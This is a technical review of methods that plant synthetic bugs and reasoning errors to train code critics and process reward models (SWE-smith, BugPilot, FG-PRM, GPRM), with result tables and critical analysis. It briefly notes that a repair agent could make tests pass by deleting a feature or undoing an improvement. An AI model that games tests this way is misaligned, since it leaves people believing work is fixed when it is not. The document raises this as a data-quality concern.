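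Their remedy resembles He and colleagues' second stage. They mixed 900 reference bugs into the repair training and rewarded the model for planting bugs similar to them. This raised the average repair rate by 7 points over training without the reference bugs, and the rate on human bugs by 3.4 points. But annotators had planted the "human" bugs on request, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on natural human errors.

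Synthetic examples can still help when real ones form the core of the training set. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) added 100 machine-written examples of each of 25 security weaknesses to a set of real examples, and the detector's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 87.4%. The test set contained none of the added examples, but it may still have resembled them in style. Careful selection may matter more than quantity. *RXSynth* (2026) cites experiments by Alrashedy and colleagues in which synthetic bugs chosen for their similarity to real ones worked better than a larger unfiltered set, and in one case training first on the full synthetic set made the detector worse.

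## SWE-smith and BugPilot: bugs written by language models and checked by test suites

Researchers who plant bugs in whole software projects mostly do so to train agents that repair code, not critics. A typical bug in their datasets comes with the correct code, the buggy code, and a test that passes on the correct code and fails on the buggy code. The same data can train a critic, which reads the buggy code. The difference between the two versions shows where the error is, and the failing test is evidence that the error is real. The correct code serves as an example in which the critic should find no errors. A repair agent has less need for the error's exact location because it only has to make the tests pass, so a dataset can suit repair agents but label its errors too vaguely for critics.

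### Four ways to break a working project

Earlier collections usually started from a past bug and then tried to get the old version of the project running, which takes a lot of manual work. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) got each project running first and added bugs afterward. They had an agent install the current version and run its tests, checked the installation by hand, and accepted the project if more than 80% of the tests passed. All bugs in a project can then share one installation. The manual work for 128 popular Python projects took about 20 hours.

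SWE-smith then makes candidate bugs in four ways. One is to have a language model, mainly OpenAI's o3-mini, rewrite a function or class. In the "modify" version, the model sees the working code and must introduce a logical bug that will break a test. The prompt suggests three kinds of bug, drawn at random from a longer list that includes off-by-one errors, outdated variables and exceptions that the code silently ignores. In the "rewrite" version, a program deletes the body of a function, and the model writes it again from its name, its description and the rest of the file. The prompt doesn't ask for a bug, but the model sometimes gets the function wrong. Strictly speaking, any resulting bug is a natural error, because the model made it while attempting a task.

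Rule-based edits need no language model. A program parses each function into a syntax tree and applies one or more of 13 rules to it. Some rules are ordinary mutation operators, while others do more damage, such as removing a loop, shuffling the lines of a function or deleting a class's parent. The program skips very simple functions, such as those that only return a stored value.

The third method reverses old pull requests, the changes that developers submit to open-source projects, which should bring back whatever those changes fixed. A mechanical reversal usually fails because the surrounding code has changed since, so Yang and colleagues gave a language model the old change and the current file, and asked it to rewrite the file without the change. They tested this on 100 Django tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench and recreated 92, of which 84 broke exactly the same tests as the original.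 Reversing a bug fix restores a mistake that a developer really made, but reversing a pull request that added a feature just removes the feature, and a critic can recognise this as an error only if it knows that the feature should be there.

Finally, a program merges bugs that have already made a test fail, usually two to five from the same file or directory, so that an agent has to repair several places at once.

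### How many candidates survive, and what they cost

For every candidate, a program applies the change, runs the project's tests, and keeps the candidate if at least one test that used to pass now fails. It discards any candidate that makes the tests run for more than two minutes. This left 50,137 bugs. The costs per surviving bug below are the cost per candidate divided by the share that survived.

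| Method | Candidates that survive | Bugs in the dataset | Cost per candidate | Cost per surviving bug | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model modifies a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ | 0.7¢ | 3 |
| Model rewrites a function | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ | 11¢ | 24 |
| Rule-based edits | 40.2% | 15,641 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Undone pull requests | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ | 16¢ | 14 |
| Combined bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

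Generating all the bugs cost about $1,000. Installing the projects cost another $160, and writing descriptions for 10,000 of the bugs cost $200. These figures leave out the computing time for the tests, which every method needs, including those that produce "free" bugs.

Survival rates don't measure the quality of the bugs. Combined bugs almost always survive because each bug in the combination had already broken a test. Candidates from the other methods can fail the check because they are harmless, like equivalent mutants, or because no test covers the behavior they break. The model that modified functions was told to break a test, which explains why it succeeded more often than the model that only rewrote them.

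*SelfAPR* (Ye, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) had combined rule-based edits with a project's own tests three years earlier. It edits an old version of the Java project that the model will later repair, so the model learns that project's names and coding conventions. The 1,039,873 training examples include the error message in the model's input, but 631,015 of them, or 61%, don't compile. A repair model can learn from these, though a critic trained on them would mostly learn to find errors that the compiler already reports.

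### Which bugs make good training material

Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt to fix the bugs, then trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, as a repair agent by having it imitate the successful attempts. Training on 5,016 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of those attempts, raised the smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified from about 7% to 40.2%.

SWE-smith compares the methods by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 trajectories from each. The model solved 9.2% of the benchmark's issues after training on undone pull requests, 8.8% after rewritten functions and 8.6% after rule-based edits, but only 5.7% after modified functions, the most common kind of bug in the dataset. Each figure has a margin of 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the three higher scores are indistinguishable. The lowest score suggests, but does not establish, that modified functions are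 the least useful for training.

In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) relied entirely on rewriting. They removed the bodies of functions and classes from seven Python projects and had Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B write them again. Of 21,804 attempts, 9,459 compiled and failed a test. In one example, from the data-checking library Pydantic, the original code decodes a piece of text and handles the error if the text is invalid. The model's version leaves out the error handling, as a hurried programmer might.

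Eleven people with Python experience tried to tell these bugs from real ones. They were right 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. They identified only 45% of the synthetic bugs, partly because they answered "real" in 60% of all cases. They saw each bug with its fix, its error log and a description by Claude, so the study tested whether a bug looks plausible once somebody has pointed it out.

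Pham and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model on either their own synthetic bugs or real bugs that people had collected. When the datasets were the same size, neither source was clearly better. With 1,000 trajectories from each source, the model trained on synthetic bugs solved one more of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite but six fewer of 317 other real bugs. With 230 bugs from each source, training on synthetic bugs gave better results on those 317 bugs, by up to ten, but not consistently on SWE-bench Lite. Synthetic bugs had their clearest advantage on SWE-bench Lite when the model was trained on more of them. Training on all 9,459 gave a score of 15.3%, compared with 13% for 2,438 real bugs.

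### BugPilot: bugs that appear while an agent adds a feature

Programmers often break old code while adding something new. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, tried to reproduce this in the SWE-smith projects. In a method called FeatAdd, they told an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to think of a new feature and add it without breaking anything. If an existing test failed afterwards, they added the changed project to the dataset. For comparison, they also told the same agent to introduce a bug on purpose, a method they call BugInstruct.

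According to the caption of the paper's overview diagram, an agent whose changes break no tests has to keep going until a test fails. If that applied to FeatAdd in practice, some of its bugs may be less accidental than they seem.

The main comparison uses the same amount of data for every method. Sonwane and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B on 5,621 trajectories from SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, a dataset made by undoing changes that people had written. They then added about 1,200 trajectories from a single source. The scores are averages over three runs on SWE-bench Verified.

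| Additional training | Issues solved | Issues solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 37.0% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% | 36.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% | 36.6% |
| BugInstruct (intended bugs) | 49.9% | 33.0% |
| FeatAdd (unintended bugs) | 51.9% | 39.4% |

FeatAdd beats BugInstruct by two points, or about ten of the 500 issues. The difference in reliability is larger, because the model trained on FeatAdd's unintended bugs had 32 more issues that it solved in every one of three runs. But the gain did not appear in a smaller model with 14 billion parameters, which scored 41.1% before the additional training and 40.4% after training on FeatAdd trajectories. Reinforcement learning on the FeatAdd bugs, in which the model learns from its own attempts, raised that score to 42.2%.

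Sonwane and colleagues also claim that training on unintended bugs gives 2% better results with half the data. They describe this comparison both as 1,200 bugs against 3,000 and as 1,200 trajectories against 2,300. The 2,300 figure roughly matches the number of successful trajectories they collected for BugInstruct. However, they don't report a score for a model trained on either larger set, so the equal-size comparison is more reliable.

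Even that comparison doesn't isolate intention, because the two kinds of bug differ in many other ways.

| Property | SWE-smith | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lines of code written | 8.8 | 14.5 | 206.5 |
| Average existing files edited | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average new files | 0.004 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| Bugs solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| Bugs solved by GPT-5 | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
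| Bugs solved by GPT-4o | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

The FeatAdd prompt required a complex change with related edits in at least two files, while the BugInstruct prompt did not. The unintended bugs are therefore surrounded by much more new code. They are also harder for the two stronger models, though not for GPT-4o. The size and spread of the changes might explain the gain. Difficulty alone probably doesn't, since Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between a bug's difficulty and its value for training.

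The prompts also influenced the kinds of bug. Sonwane and colleagues used a language model to sort the bugs into ten categories, and found that FeatAdd bugs are spread across them more evenly than BugInstruct bugs, much as real bugs are. Most BugInstruct bugs concern corrupted state or objects that two parts of a program share by mistake. BugInstruct agents were prompted to write bugs that only a debugger could reveal, with shared objects, global variables and hidden changes of state suggested as ways to make them. An agent that followed those suggestions would produce this narrow range. To isolate the effect of intention, one could ask an agent to add an equally large feature and hide a deliberate bug in it.

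FeatAdd bugs are attractive for training a critic because they are natural errors by a capable model, and a critic that reviews code from such models will meet more of the same. Their labels are less precise than SWE-smith's, though. If a SWE-smith bug changes three lines, the error is in those lines, but if a new feature adds 200 lines and breaks a test, the test doesn't show which of them are wrong, and most are probably fine. A successful repair could narrow this down if it changes only a few lines and leaves the feature in place. But an agent could also make the tests pass by deleting the feature, which would give the critic no useful location.

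The supply of such bugs also depends on the model making mistakes. Sonwane and colleagues note that the method may lose its value for teaching smaller models once the stronger model stops breaking tests.

### Injectors trained on real mistakes

Researchers can train a smaller model on mistakes people have made instead of prompting a general model for bugs. The simplest way is to reverse a collection of bug fixes. If a programmer corrected `range(5)` to `range(4)`, the smaller model receives the corrected line and learns to produce the faulty one.

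*TraceFixer* (Bouzenia, Ding and colleagues, 2023) trained an injector in this way on 47,314 single-line fixes from open-source Python projects. The injector is a small version of CodeT5, a model already trained on a large amount of code. It reads a correct program with one line marked and writes a buggy replacement for that line. It wrote three replacements for every line of 9,600 short programs, which gave about 850,000 candidates.

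They ran the correct and the changed program on the same input and recorded the value of every variable after each line. They kept a candidate only if the two records differed at some point, whether or not it failed a test. They also discarded programs that crashed or behaved randomly. This left about 103,000 examples, or 12%. The point where the records first differ is useful to a critic because it shows where the error takes effect. But a difference doesn't prove there is a bug. For example, sorting a list before adding up its numbers changes the list but not the total.

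The repair model trained on these examples received the buggy line, a short record of the variables, and the value one of them should have had. Its first suggestion was right for 63% of new injected bugs in the same collection of programs, but for only 2 of 20 real bugs. Within ten suggestions, it repaired 87% of the injected bugs and half of the real ones. Bouzenia and colleagues attribute the drop partly to distribution shift and partly to the real projects, which are more complicated and call code in many other files. Training the injector on real fixes did not close the gap, although 20 bugs are too few to measure it well.

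The injector in *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) can change several lines. Its training data comes from a programming website where users submit solutions until one is accepted. For a given problem, Szalontai and colleagues paired a user's accepted solution with a similar one from the same user that gave a wrong answer. After filtering, 10,310 pairs remained.

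Their first attempts failed in an instructive way. When they trained models to read a correct program and write out a complete buggy version, the models often copied the program without changing anything. They solved this by training WizardCoder-13B-Python, an open coding model, to write a diff instead. A diff marks deleted lines with a minus sign and inserted lines with a plus sign, as in this example:

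```diff
 def total(prices):
     s = 0
-    for p in prices:
+    for p in prices[1:]:
         s += p
     return s
```

A diff mostly describes the change, so an injector that writes one is much less likely to leave the program unchanged. The diff also provides the exact location of the error for a critic's training data.

Szalontai and colleagues sampled ten diffs for each of 3,438 correct programs. They removed duplicates, programs that Python couldn't parse, programs that passed all their tests, and those that differed too much from the original. This left 12,629 buggy programs, or 37% of the attempts, with a median of three changed lines.

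One filter on the training pairs is meant to exclude harmless changes such as `a + b` to `b + a`. It sorts the characters of the deleted and inserted lines and rejects pairs that are then too similar. But `a - b` and `b - a` also contain the same characters, as do two calls with their arguments swapped, so the filter also removes real mistakes of the kind DeepBugs was built to find. This leaves the injector few examples from which to learn them.

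Four models, each with at most 1.5 billion parameters, became better at repairing bugs from two other benchmarks after training on these programs. Szalontai and colleagues take this as evidence that their bugs are realistic. The improvement shows that the bugs are useful for training, but without a comparison with other planted bugs, it doesn't show that realism is the reason.

### Bugs that give themselves away

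A language model told to plant a bug may also leave a sign of it in the code. Szalontai and colleagues found several examples in DebugBench, an earlier collection of bugs that GPT-4 inserted into short programs. One program contains a variable called `unclosedString` whose value starts with "bug introduction". Another has the word "bug" in the middle of an expression, and a third includes the comment "Here is the bug". They don't report how common such signs are, but they did count a cruder flaw. A Python interpreter would immediately reject 832 of the 1,414 Python programs in DebugBench because they can't be parsed.

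Yang and colleagues saw the same tendency in SWE-smith. Models tended to add comments pointing out the bug unless told not to, so the SWE-smith prompt forbids such comments.

A comment like this gives a repair agent an unfair hint, but it does more harm to a critic, which can learn to look for the comment and ignore the code. Such a critic will find nothing in a program whose author didn't know about the bug. The tests don't prevent this, because a comment doesn't change which tests the bug breaks. Detecting such signs requires a separate check, either searching the changed lines for suspicious words or training a simple classifier to see whether it can spot the planted bugs too easily.

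Some signs of an injected bug, such as the model's writing style, are harder to search for. In a rewritten function, a language model wrote the whole body, while a person usually wrote the correct version. If a critic's training data contained only these two versions, the critic could score well by recognising the model's style. Something similar could happen with FeatAdd, where more than half of the new lines are documentation. Using the attempts that break no test as correct examples would partly fix this, because they come from the same model. Some of them will contain bugs that the tests don't cover, so their labels would be less reliable than those of the original code.

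### What the tests don't catch

As with mutants, filtering by tests discards every bug that the tests miss, so the surviving bugs are concentrated in well-tested code. Pham and colleagues deliberately strengthened this bias in about 40% of their dataset by choosing functions with probability proportional to the number of tests that run them, because they expected functions run by more tests to be more important. Untested functions were never chosen. This is a sensible way to get many verified bugs for a repair agent, but it suits a critic less well, because poorly tested code may contain different kinds of mistakes.

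Most tests compare a program's output with the expected one, so they also miss flaws that leave the output unchanged:

- Security: a program that pastes a visitor's text directly into a database query returns the right records for ordinary names, but an attacker can type a command instead of a name.
- Speed: a program that compares every item with every other may give the right answer on a short test list and take hours on a long one. SWE-smith's two-minute limit even removes candidates that are slow enough for the tests to reveal the problem.
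- Style: a misleading variable name or a block of duplicated code makes later mistakes more likely without affecting any result.

A project can have tests for some of these flaws, such as sending login details to the wrong website, which one of BugPilot's ten categories covers. But such a test exists only if a developer thought of the danger. The original code may also contain flaws of this kind, and since it passes its tests, it would enter a critic's training data as correct. Besides not learning to report these flaws, the critic would then learn to accept them.

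The check can also accept a change that isn't a bug. In one BugPilot example, the agent added a new category of data to Faker, a library that generates fake names and addresses. A test failed because it compared the available categories with a fixed list. In another, the agent changed Pygments, a library that colours program code, and a test failed with a message congratulating the developer on improving the contrast. Both tests needed updating, and the code may have been fine. A repair agent could pass the Pygments test by reducing the contrast again, and a critic trained on the same example would learn to report the improved contrast as an error.

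## FG-PRM and its successors: language models told to corrupt one step of a solution

A test suite can show that a planted bug broke a program, but no such test exists for a single step of a mathematical solution. A script can check the final answer against the known one, but this reveals little about any particular step. People who plant errors in mathematics therefore depend heavily on the language model that writes them. In *Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Language Model Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Du and Luo (2024) had Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, replace a step of a correct solution with a false one. They used the results to train FG-PRM, a process reward model, to detect six types of error. Other critics, such as EurusPRM-Stage2, also learned from mathematical errors planted by language models.

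### Six kinds of false step

Li and colleagues call every error a "hallucination". These are their six types, with examples adapted from the paper.

| Type | What is wrong with the step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | It misstates the question | The question says that 2 apples were given away, and the step says 3 |
| Logical inconsistency | It contradicts an earlier step | One step says that a week has 7 days, and the next multiplies 24 hours by 6 |
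| Instruction inconsistency | It does something the question didn't ask for | The question asks for a fraction, and the step gives 0.25 |
| Calculation error | It gets the arithmetic or a formula wrong | 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 |
| Factual inconsistency | It contradicts a known fact | The capital of Australia is Sydney |
| Fabrication | It relies on a claim that nobody can verify | Atlantis has about 1.2 million inhabitants |

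The first version of the paper called the fourth type "logical error" and also counted invalid conclusions under it.

The list of six error types lets Li and colleagues control the mix of errors. A model asked only for "a mistake" might write mostly arithmetic slips. They gave each type an equal share, which is a strange choice for mathematics because, as they concede, ignored instructions and fabrications are less frequent there than calculation errors.

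### From a correct step to a false one

Li and colleagues use two prompts. In the first, they give Llama3-70B a question and its correct solution up to some step, and ask whether that step contains the material required for a given type of error. A calculation error requires a calculation or formula. A context inconsistency requires something repeated from the question, and a logical inconsistency requires something repeated from an earlier step. A factual inconsistency requires a fact about the outside world. The model outputs an explanation of its decision, followed by "Yes" or "No".

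If the answer is "Yes", the second prompt contains the question, the correct steps before that point, and an instruction to write a next step that continues the reasoning incorrectly. It also includes instructions for the chosen type and two demonstrations, each with an explanation of why the step is false. The error should be subtle and fit the rest of the solution.

Take this question: pencils come in boxes of 12, Mia buys 4 boxes and gives away 9 pencils, so how many does she have left? A correct solution is:

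1. Mia buys 4 × 12 = 48 pencils.
2. She gives away 9 pencils, so she has 48 − 9 = 39.
3. The answer is 39.

Step 2 contains a subtraction, so it can carry a calculation error. It also repeats the number 9 from the question, so it can carry a context inconsistency. It can't carry a factual inconsistency, because it states no fact about the outside world. Two false versions might read:

- Calculation error: "She gives away 9 pencils, so she has 48 − 9 = 41."
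- Context inconsistency: "She gives away 6 pencils, so she has 48 − 6 = 42."

The subtraction in the context inconsistency example is correct, so a critic would miss the error if it checked only the arithmetic but catch it if it compared the step with the question. This is a good argument for planting errors by type.

The demonstrations aren't always as subtle as the instructions require. One example of a calculation error gives the sum of $750 and $20 as $7,800. Fabrications can be even stranger. In a problem about the cross product of two vectors, Llama3-70B wrote that the "Chrono Vector", which it said Dr. Sophia Patel had recently discovered, requires an extra factor that depends on time. A language model is unlikely to write this when trying to solve the problem correctly, so a critic gains little from learning to spot it.

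### Steps that are "wrong" only by label

Li and colleagues checked 50 planted errors of each type by hand, judging whether each one matched its intended type, was plausible in context and was consistent with the logic of the problem. The success rate ranged from 88% for context inconsistencies to 100% for fabrications and averaged 94%. However, some of the paper's own examples suggest that the check was too lenient.

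In one problem, the solver must find the distance between the centres of the inscribed and circumscribed circles of a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13. The step planted as an instruction inconsistency uses the fact that the triangle is right-angled to calculate its area as ½ × 5 × 12 = 30. This area is correct, and the original solution needs it and calculates it three steps later. Li and colleagues list the planted step as a success, but a critic trained on this example learns to reject a correct and useful step.

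One of their listed failures shows how this can happen. The problem defines a∗b as a^b + b and asks for (1∗2)∗3. The model was supposed to contradict an earlier step, but it wrote that 1∗2 = 3 and therefore 3∗3 = 3³ + 3 = 30, which is the right answer, reached faster than in the original solution. Such steps are the mathematical counterpart of equivalent mutants, and there is no test suite to filter them out.

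Another planted step is false but doesn't change the result. It copies a function with the powers x⁷ and x⁵ as x⁵ and x³, then evaluates it at x = −1, where every odd power of x is −1. The label correctly marks the step as an error in this case, although a check of the final answer would have suggested otherwise.

### How six models produce one score

FG-PRM consists of six separate PRMs, one for each type of error. Each reads the question and the solution, and decides for every step whether it contains an error of its own type. To score a whole solution, Li and colleagues add up all the decisions:

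$$R(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{6}\sum_{i=1}^{L} r_t(x,y_i)$$

Here x is the question, y is a solution with L steps, and r_t is +1 if the model for type t finds no error in step y_i and −1 if it finds one. The correct pencil solution would ideally score 6 × 3 = 18. If the calculation model found an error in step 2 and the other models found no errors, the score would be 17 − 1 = 16.

Taken literally, the formula favours long solutions. A flawless solution with four steps scores 24, while one with six steps and three objections scores 33 − 3 = 30. Using the lowest step score, as some other groups do, would avoid this.

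### Choosing among 64 solutions

In the main experiment, Llama3-70B wrote 64 solutions to each problem in MATH and in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school problems. Each critic picked the solution it scored highest, and Li and colleagues counted how often the answer was right. They built the critics on the fairly small Longformer and the larger Llama3-8B. The differences between the critics are clearest on MATH.

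| Way of choosing | Training solutions per dataset | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no critic | None | 0.48 |
| One PRM trained on human labels | 700 | 0.53 |
| One PRM trained on injected errors, right-or-wrong labels | 12,000 | 0.54 |
| One PRM trained on injected errors, seven labels | 12,000 | 0.54 |
| FG-PRM (six PRMs) | 12,000 | 0.57–0.58 |

FG-PRM trained on about 17 times as many solutions as the human-labelled PRM, which weakens Li and colleagues' conclusion that their synthetic data works better than costlier human labels. Human labels are expensive, so some difference in size is fair, but PRM800K already offered 75,000 human-labelled solutions to MATH problems. A fairer comparison is between the two single PRMs with right-or-wrong labels, where training on 12,000 solutions with injected errors beat training on 700 human-labelled solutions by one point. Li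 and colleagues take this to mean that more data alone doesn't help much, but it could equally mean that a critic learns much less from an injected error than from a natural error marked by a person.

The remaining gain, from 0.54 to 0.57 or 0.58, could come from FG-PRM's more detailed labels or from its use of more models. The PRM with seven labels helps to separate these causes because it has the detailed labels without the extra models. It is a single Longformer that assigns each step to one of the six error types or to "no error", and it did no better than the PRM with right-or-wrong labels. Li and colleagues blame imbalance in its training data, since each type of error is rare and the model can do well by answering "no error". They may be right, but six models voting together often do better than one even if all six learn the same task, and Li and colleagues didn't test six PRMs with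 right-or-wrong labels.

They did remove the six models one at a time, using the version of FG-PRM based on Llama3-8B.

| Model removed | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 0.58 |
| Instruction inconsistency | 0.56 |
| Fabrication | 0.56 |
| Context inconsistency | 0.55 |
| Factual inconsistency | 0.55 |
| Logical inconsistency | 0.54 |
| Calculation error | 0.53 |

As expected, the calculation model matters most. The three-point drop from removing the factual model is harder to explain, since few MATH problems depend on facts about the world. Perhaps each model learned to detect errors in general, in which case much of FG-PRM's advantage would come from combining the outputs of six models.

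The base model also matters. Building FG-PRM on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, raised its accuracy on MATH to 0.60. A PRM trained on 400,000 examples with Monte Carlo labels from Math-Shepherd reached 0.56, but it used a different base model, Mistral-7B. FG-PRM lost only about one point on MATH when it was trained on errors planted in solutions to the easier GSM8K problems.

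### FG-PRM on natural errors

Li and colleagues had people label the steps of model-written solutions to 50 problems to test whether the six models recognise natural errors. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The table gives F1 scores for FG-PRM on planted and natural errors, and for two general models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3, on the natural ones.

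| Type of error | FG-PRM, planted | FG-PRM, natural | ChatGPT, natural | Claude, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | 0.488 | 0.526 | 0.442 | 0.434 |
| Logical inconsistency | 0.549 | 0.575 | 0.552 | 0.460 |
| Instruction inconsistency | 0.529 | 0.513 | 0.510 | 0.478 |
| Logical error, including calculation | 0.398 | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.359 |
| Factual inconsistency | 0.422 | 0.426 | 0.487 | 0.428 |
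| Fabrication | 0.608 | 0.484 | 0.840 | 0.758 |
| Average of the rows | 0.499 | 0.484 | 0.535 | 0.486 |

FG-PRM does almost as well on natural errors as on planted ones. The whole drop in its average comes from fabrications, where the planted examples were the least realistic. This result is much better than that of the detectors trained on planted code bugs, but 50 problems is a small sample and the scores are low to begin with. ChatGPT's average rose slightly, from 0.513 on planted errors to 0.535 on natural ones, so the natural errors in this set were probably no harder.

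The 2024 abstract states that FG-PRM outperforms both general models at detecting errors. It outperforms them on three of the six types of natural error, but its average is below ChatGPT's on both sets. The abstract of the published version, Li, Luo and Du (2025), *FG-PRM*, omits the comparison. Among natural errors, FG-PRM scores lowest on logical and calculation errors, the type that matters most for choosing answers on MATH.

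### An error in the showcase

The paper illustrates FG-PRM with a problem about a rectangular solid that has a volume of 385 and edges of prime length. The edges must be 5, 7 and 11, so the surface area is 2(35 + 77 + 55) = 334. The sixth step of the model's solution reads:

$$2(5)(7)+2(7)(11)+2(5)(11)=74+154+110=338$$

But 2 × 5 × 7 is 70, not 74. The 74 doesn't look like a misprint, because 74 + 154 + 110 is 338. FG-PRM nevertheless gives the step a score of 0.87, where a high score means the step looks correct. The PRM with right-or-wrong labels also gives it a high score, though a lower one, 0.72.

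Li and colleagues present the example because of step 7, which claims that the expression simplifies to 14·11 + 22·11 + 10·11. That sum is 506, so the step is wrong. FG-PRM scores it 0.07 and labels it a logical inconsistency, while the PRM with right-or-wrong labels misses the error and scores it 0.80. But ProcessBench would mark FG-PRM's answer wrong, because the first error is in step 6. Step 8 gives the correct answer, 334, which doesn't follow from step 6 or step 7, and FG-PRM scores this step 0.88.

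### What should follow the false step

Once a model has corrupted a step, somebody has to decide what to do with the rest of the solution. Suppose that step 2 of the pencil solution now says 48 − 9 = 41. There are three options:

- Stop there. The solution ends with the false step. PRM800K's labellers did much the same with natural errors when they stopped at the first negative step.
- Keep the old steps. The solution continues with "The answer is 39", which is correct but contradicts step 2.
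- Carry the error forward. The solution continues with "The answer is 41", as it would if a solver had really made the mistake.

FG-PRM's second prompt has the language model write only the false step. Ending the solution there avoids the question of how to label later steps. But if every flawed solution ends at its error, the critic never trains on a complete one, and it could learn to treat an early ending as a sign of error.

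Keeping the original steps after the corrupted one takes little work, but a critic that can read ahead could then find the planted error by noticing that 41 becomes 39, without checking the subtraction. Solvers seldom make a mistake and then continue as if they hadn't, so this shortcut would rarely work on natural errors.

Carrying the error forward removes the clue and produces the most natural solution, but a model must then rewrite every later step that depends on the false one. The model might correct the error along the way or add a second one. The label for "The answer is 41" is also debatable, since the step follows correctly from a false premise.

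### GPRM: planted errors carried forward, then natural ones

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, carry the error forward because their critic reads the whole solution before it judges a step. Most PRMs see only the question and the steps so far. GPRM also sees the later steps, together with its own verdicts on the earlier ones. It then writes a short analysis that asks four questions about the step:

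- Is it consistent with the earlier steps?
- Do the later steps make reasonable use of it?
- Does it still serve the question?
- Are its logic and arithmetic correct?

GPRM is a scoring critic because its analysis ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect, though the analysis is also a kind of written critique.

For the first stage of training, Zhang and colleagues selected 80,000 difficult examples from OpenMathInstruct-2, a large collection of solved problems. A much larger teacher model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, corrupted one step of each solution and rewrote the rest to match. Half of the errors concern consistency with earlier steps, a quarter concern the logic or arithmetic of the step itself, an eighth concern the question, and an eighth concern the later steps. These shares are based on how often such errors occur in PRM800K. This is more sensible than FG-PRM's equal shares, although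 Zhang and colleagues didn't try other mixtures.

The teacher also writes the analysis that GPRM learns to imitate. If its verdict on the step disagrees with the label, it is prompted again to correct itself. This guarantees agreement but discards useful evidence, because a strong model that finds nothing wrong with a planted "error" may be right. Oddly, the paper defines the first-stage data only in terms of corrupted steps. GPRM almost certainly trained on correct steps too, since after this stage it accepts 92% of the correct GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench, but the paper doesn't give their share of the data.

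The second stage uses natural errors with human labels, taken from 10,000 difficult examples in PRM800K. These solutions stop at the first error, so Zhang and colleagues had the teacher write up to five continuations for each and kept those that ended in a wrong answer. They then had GPRM judge each step eight times and kept the steps it misjudged at least once, which left about 20,000 training examples.

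GPRM learns from these by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt k earns a reward r_k of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. Training encourages or discourages it according to its advantage over the average of the K = 8 attempts:

$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j$$

If six of the eight verdicts are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75.

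Keeping only the continuations that end in a wrong answer misses solutions that contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer, such as FG-PRM's showcase example. These solutions are common for Olympiad-level problems.

### GPRM's results

Zhang and colleagues trained versions with 4 and 14 billion parameters. PRMBench, unlike ProcessBench, tests whether a critic can find every wrong step in a solution.

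| Critic | PRMBench | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (human labels) | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| R-PRM-7B-DPO | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-4B, first stage only | 72.9 | 72.3 |
| GPRM-4B, both stages | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B, both stages | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini (a general OpenAI model) | 68.8 | 87.9 |

The paper claims a lead of 7.8 points on PRMBench and 5.4 on ProcessBench over strong rivals, but these are the larger GPRM's margins over R-PRM. GenPRM is a stronger rival in the same tables. On ProcessBench, GPRM-4B only matches it, and GPRM-14B leads it by 1.5 points. GPRM-4B has fewer parameters than GenPRM, but it started from the newer Qwen3, and the paper gives no score for Qwen3-4B before the training. It is therefore unclear how much of the result comes from the planted errors.

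The first stage, which trains on planted errors, brings GPRM-4B to 72.3 on ProcessBench, and the second, which trains on natural errors, adds only two points. Those two points may not come from the natural errors, because the second stage also changes the training method. In He and colleagues' work on code, by contrast, most of the precision came from the second stage, which used real bugs. When Zhang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on natural errors without the first stage, it failed to converge. Similarly, two of He and colleagues' three detectors learned nothing from real bugs alone.

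Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of GPRM-4B after the first stage.

| Version | PRMBench | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 | 72.3 |
| Without verdicts on earlier steps | 69.8 | 61.1 |
| Without later steps | 71.6 | 56.3 |
| Without either | 66.2 | 57.0 |
| Without the check of the step itself | 68.7 | 62.9 |
| Without the check against the question | 69.9 | 64.7 |

Reading the later steps of a solution helps a critic most when it has to find the first error. Zhang and colleagues explain that a solver may try an approach, notice a problem and abandon it, and a critic that can't read ahead mistakes the abandoned attempt for an error. The critic pointed to the wrong place in 37.6% of cases without the later steps, compared with 15.7% when it could read them.

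None of these versions changes how the errors were planted. Testing whether carrying errors forward helps would require training a second GPRM on the same planted steps followed by the original steps, and comparing the two models on natural errors. The ablations show that reading ahead helps, which makes realistic later steps more important, but the evidence for carrying errors forward is only indirect.

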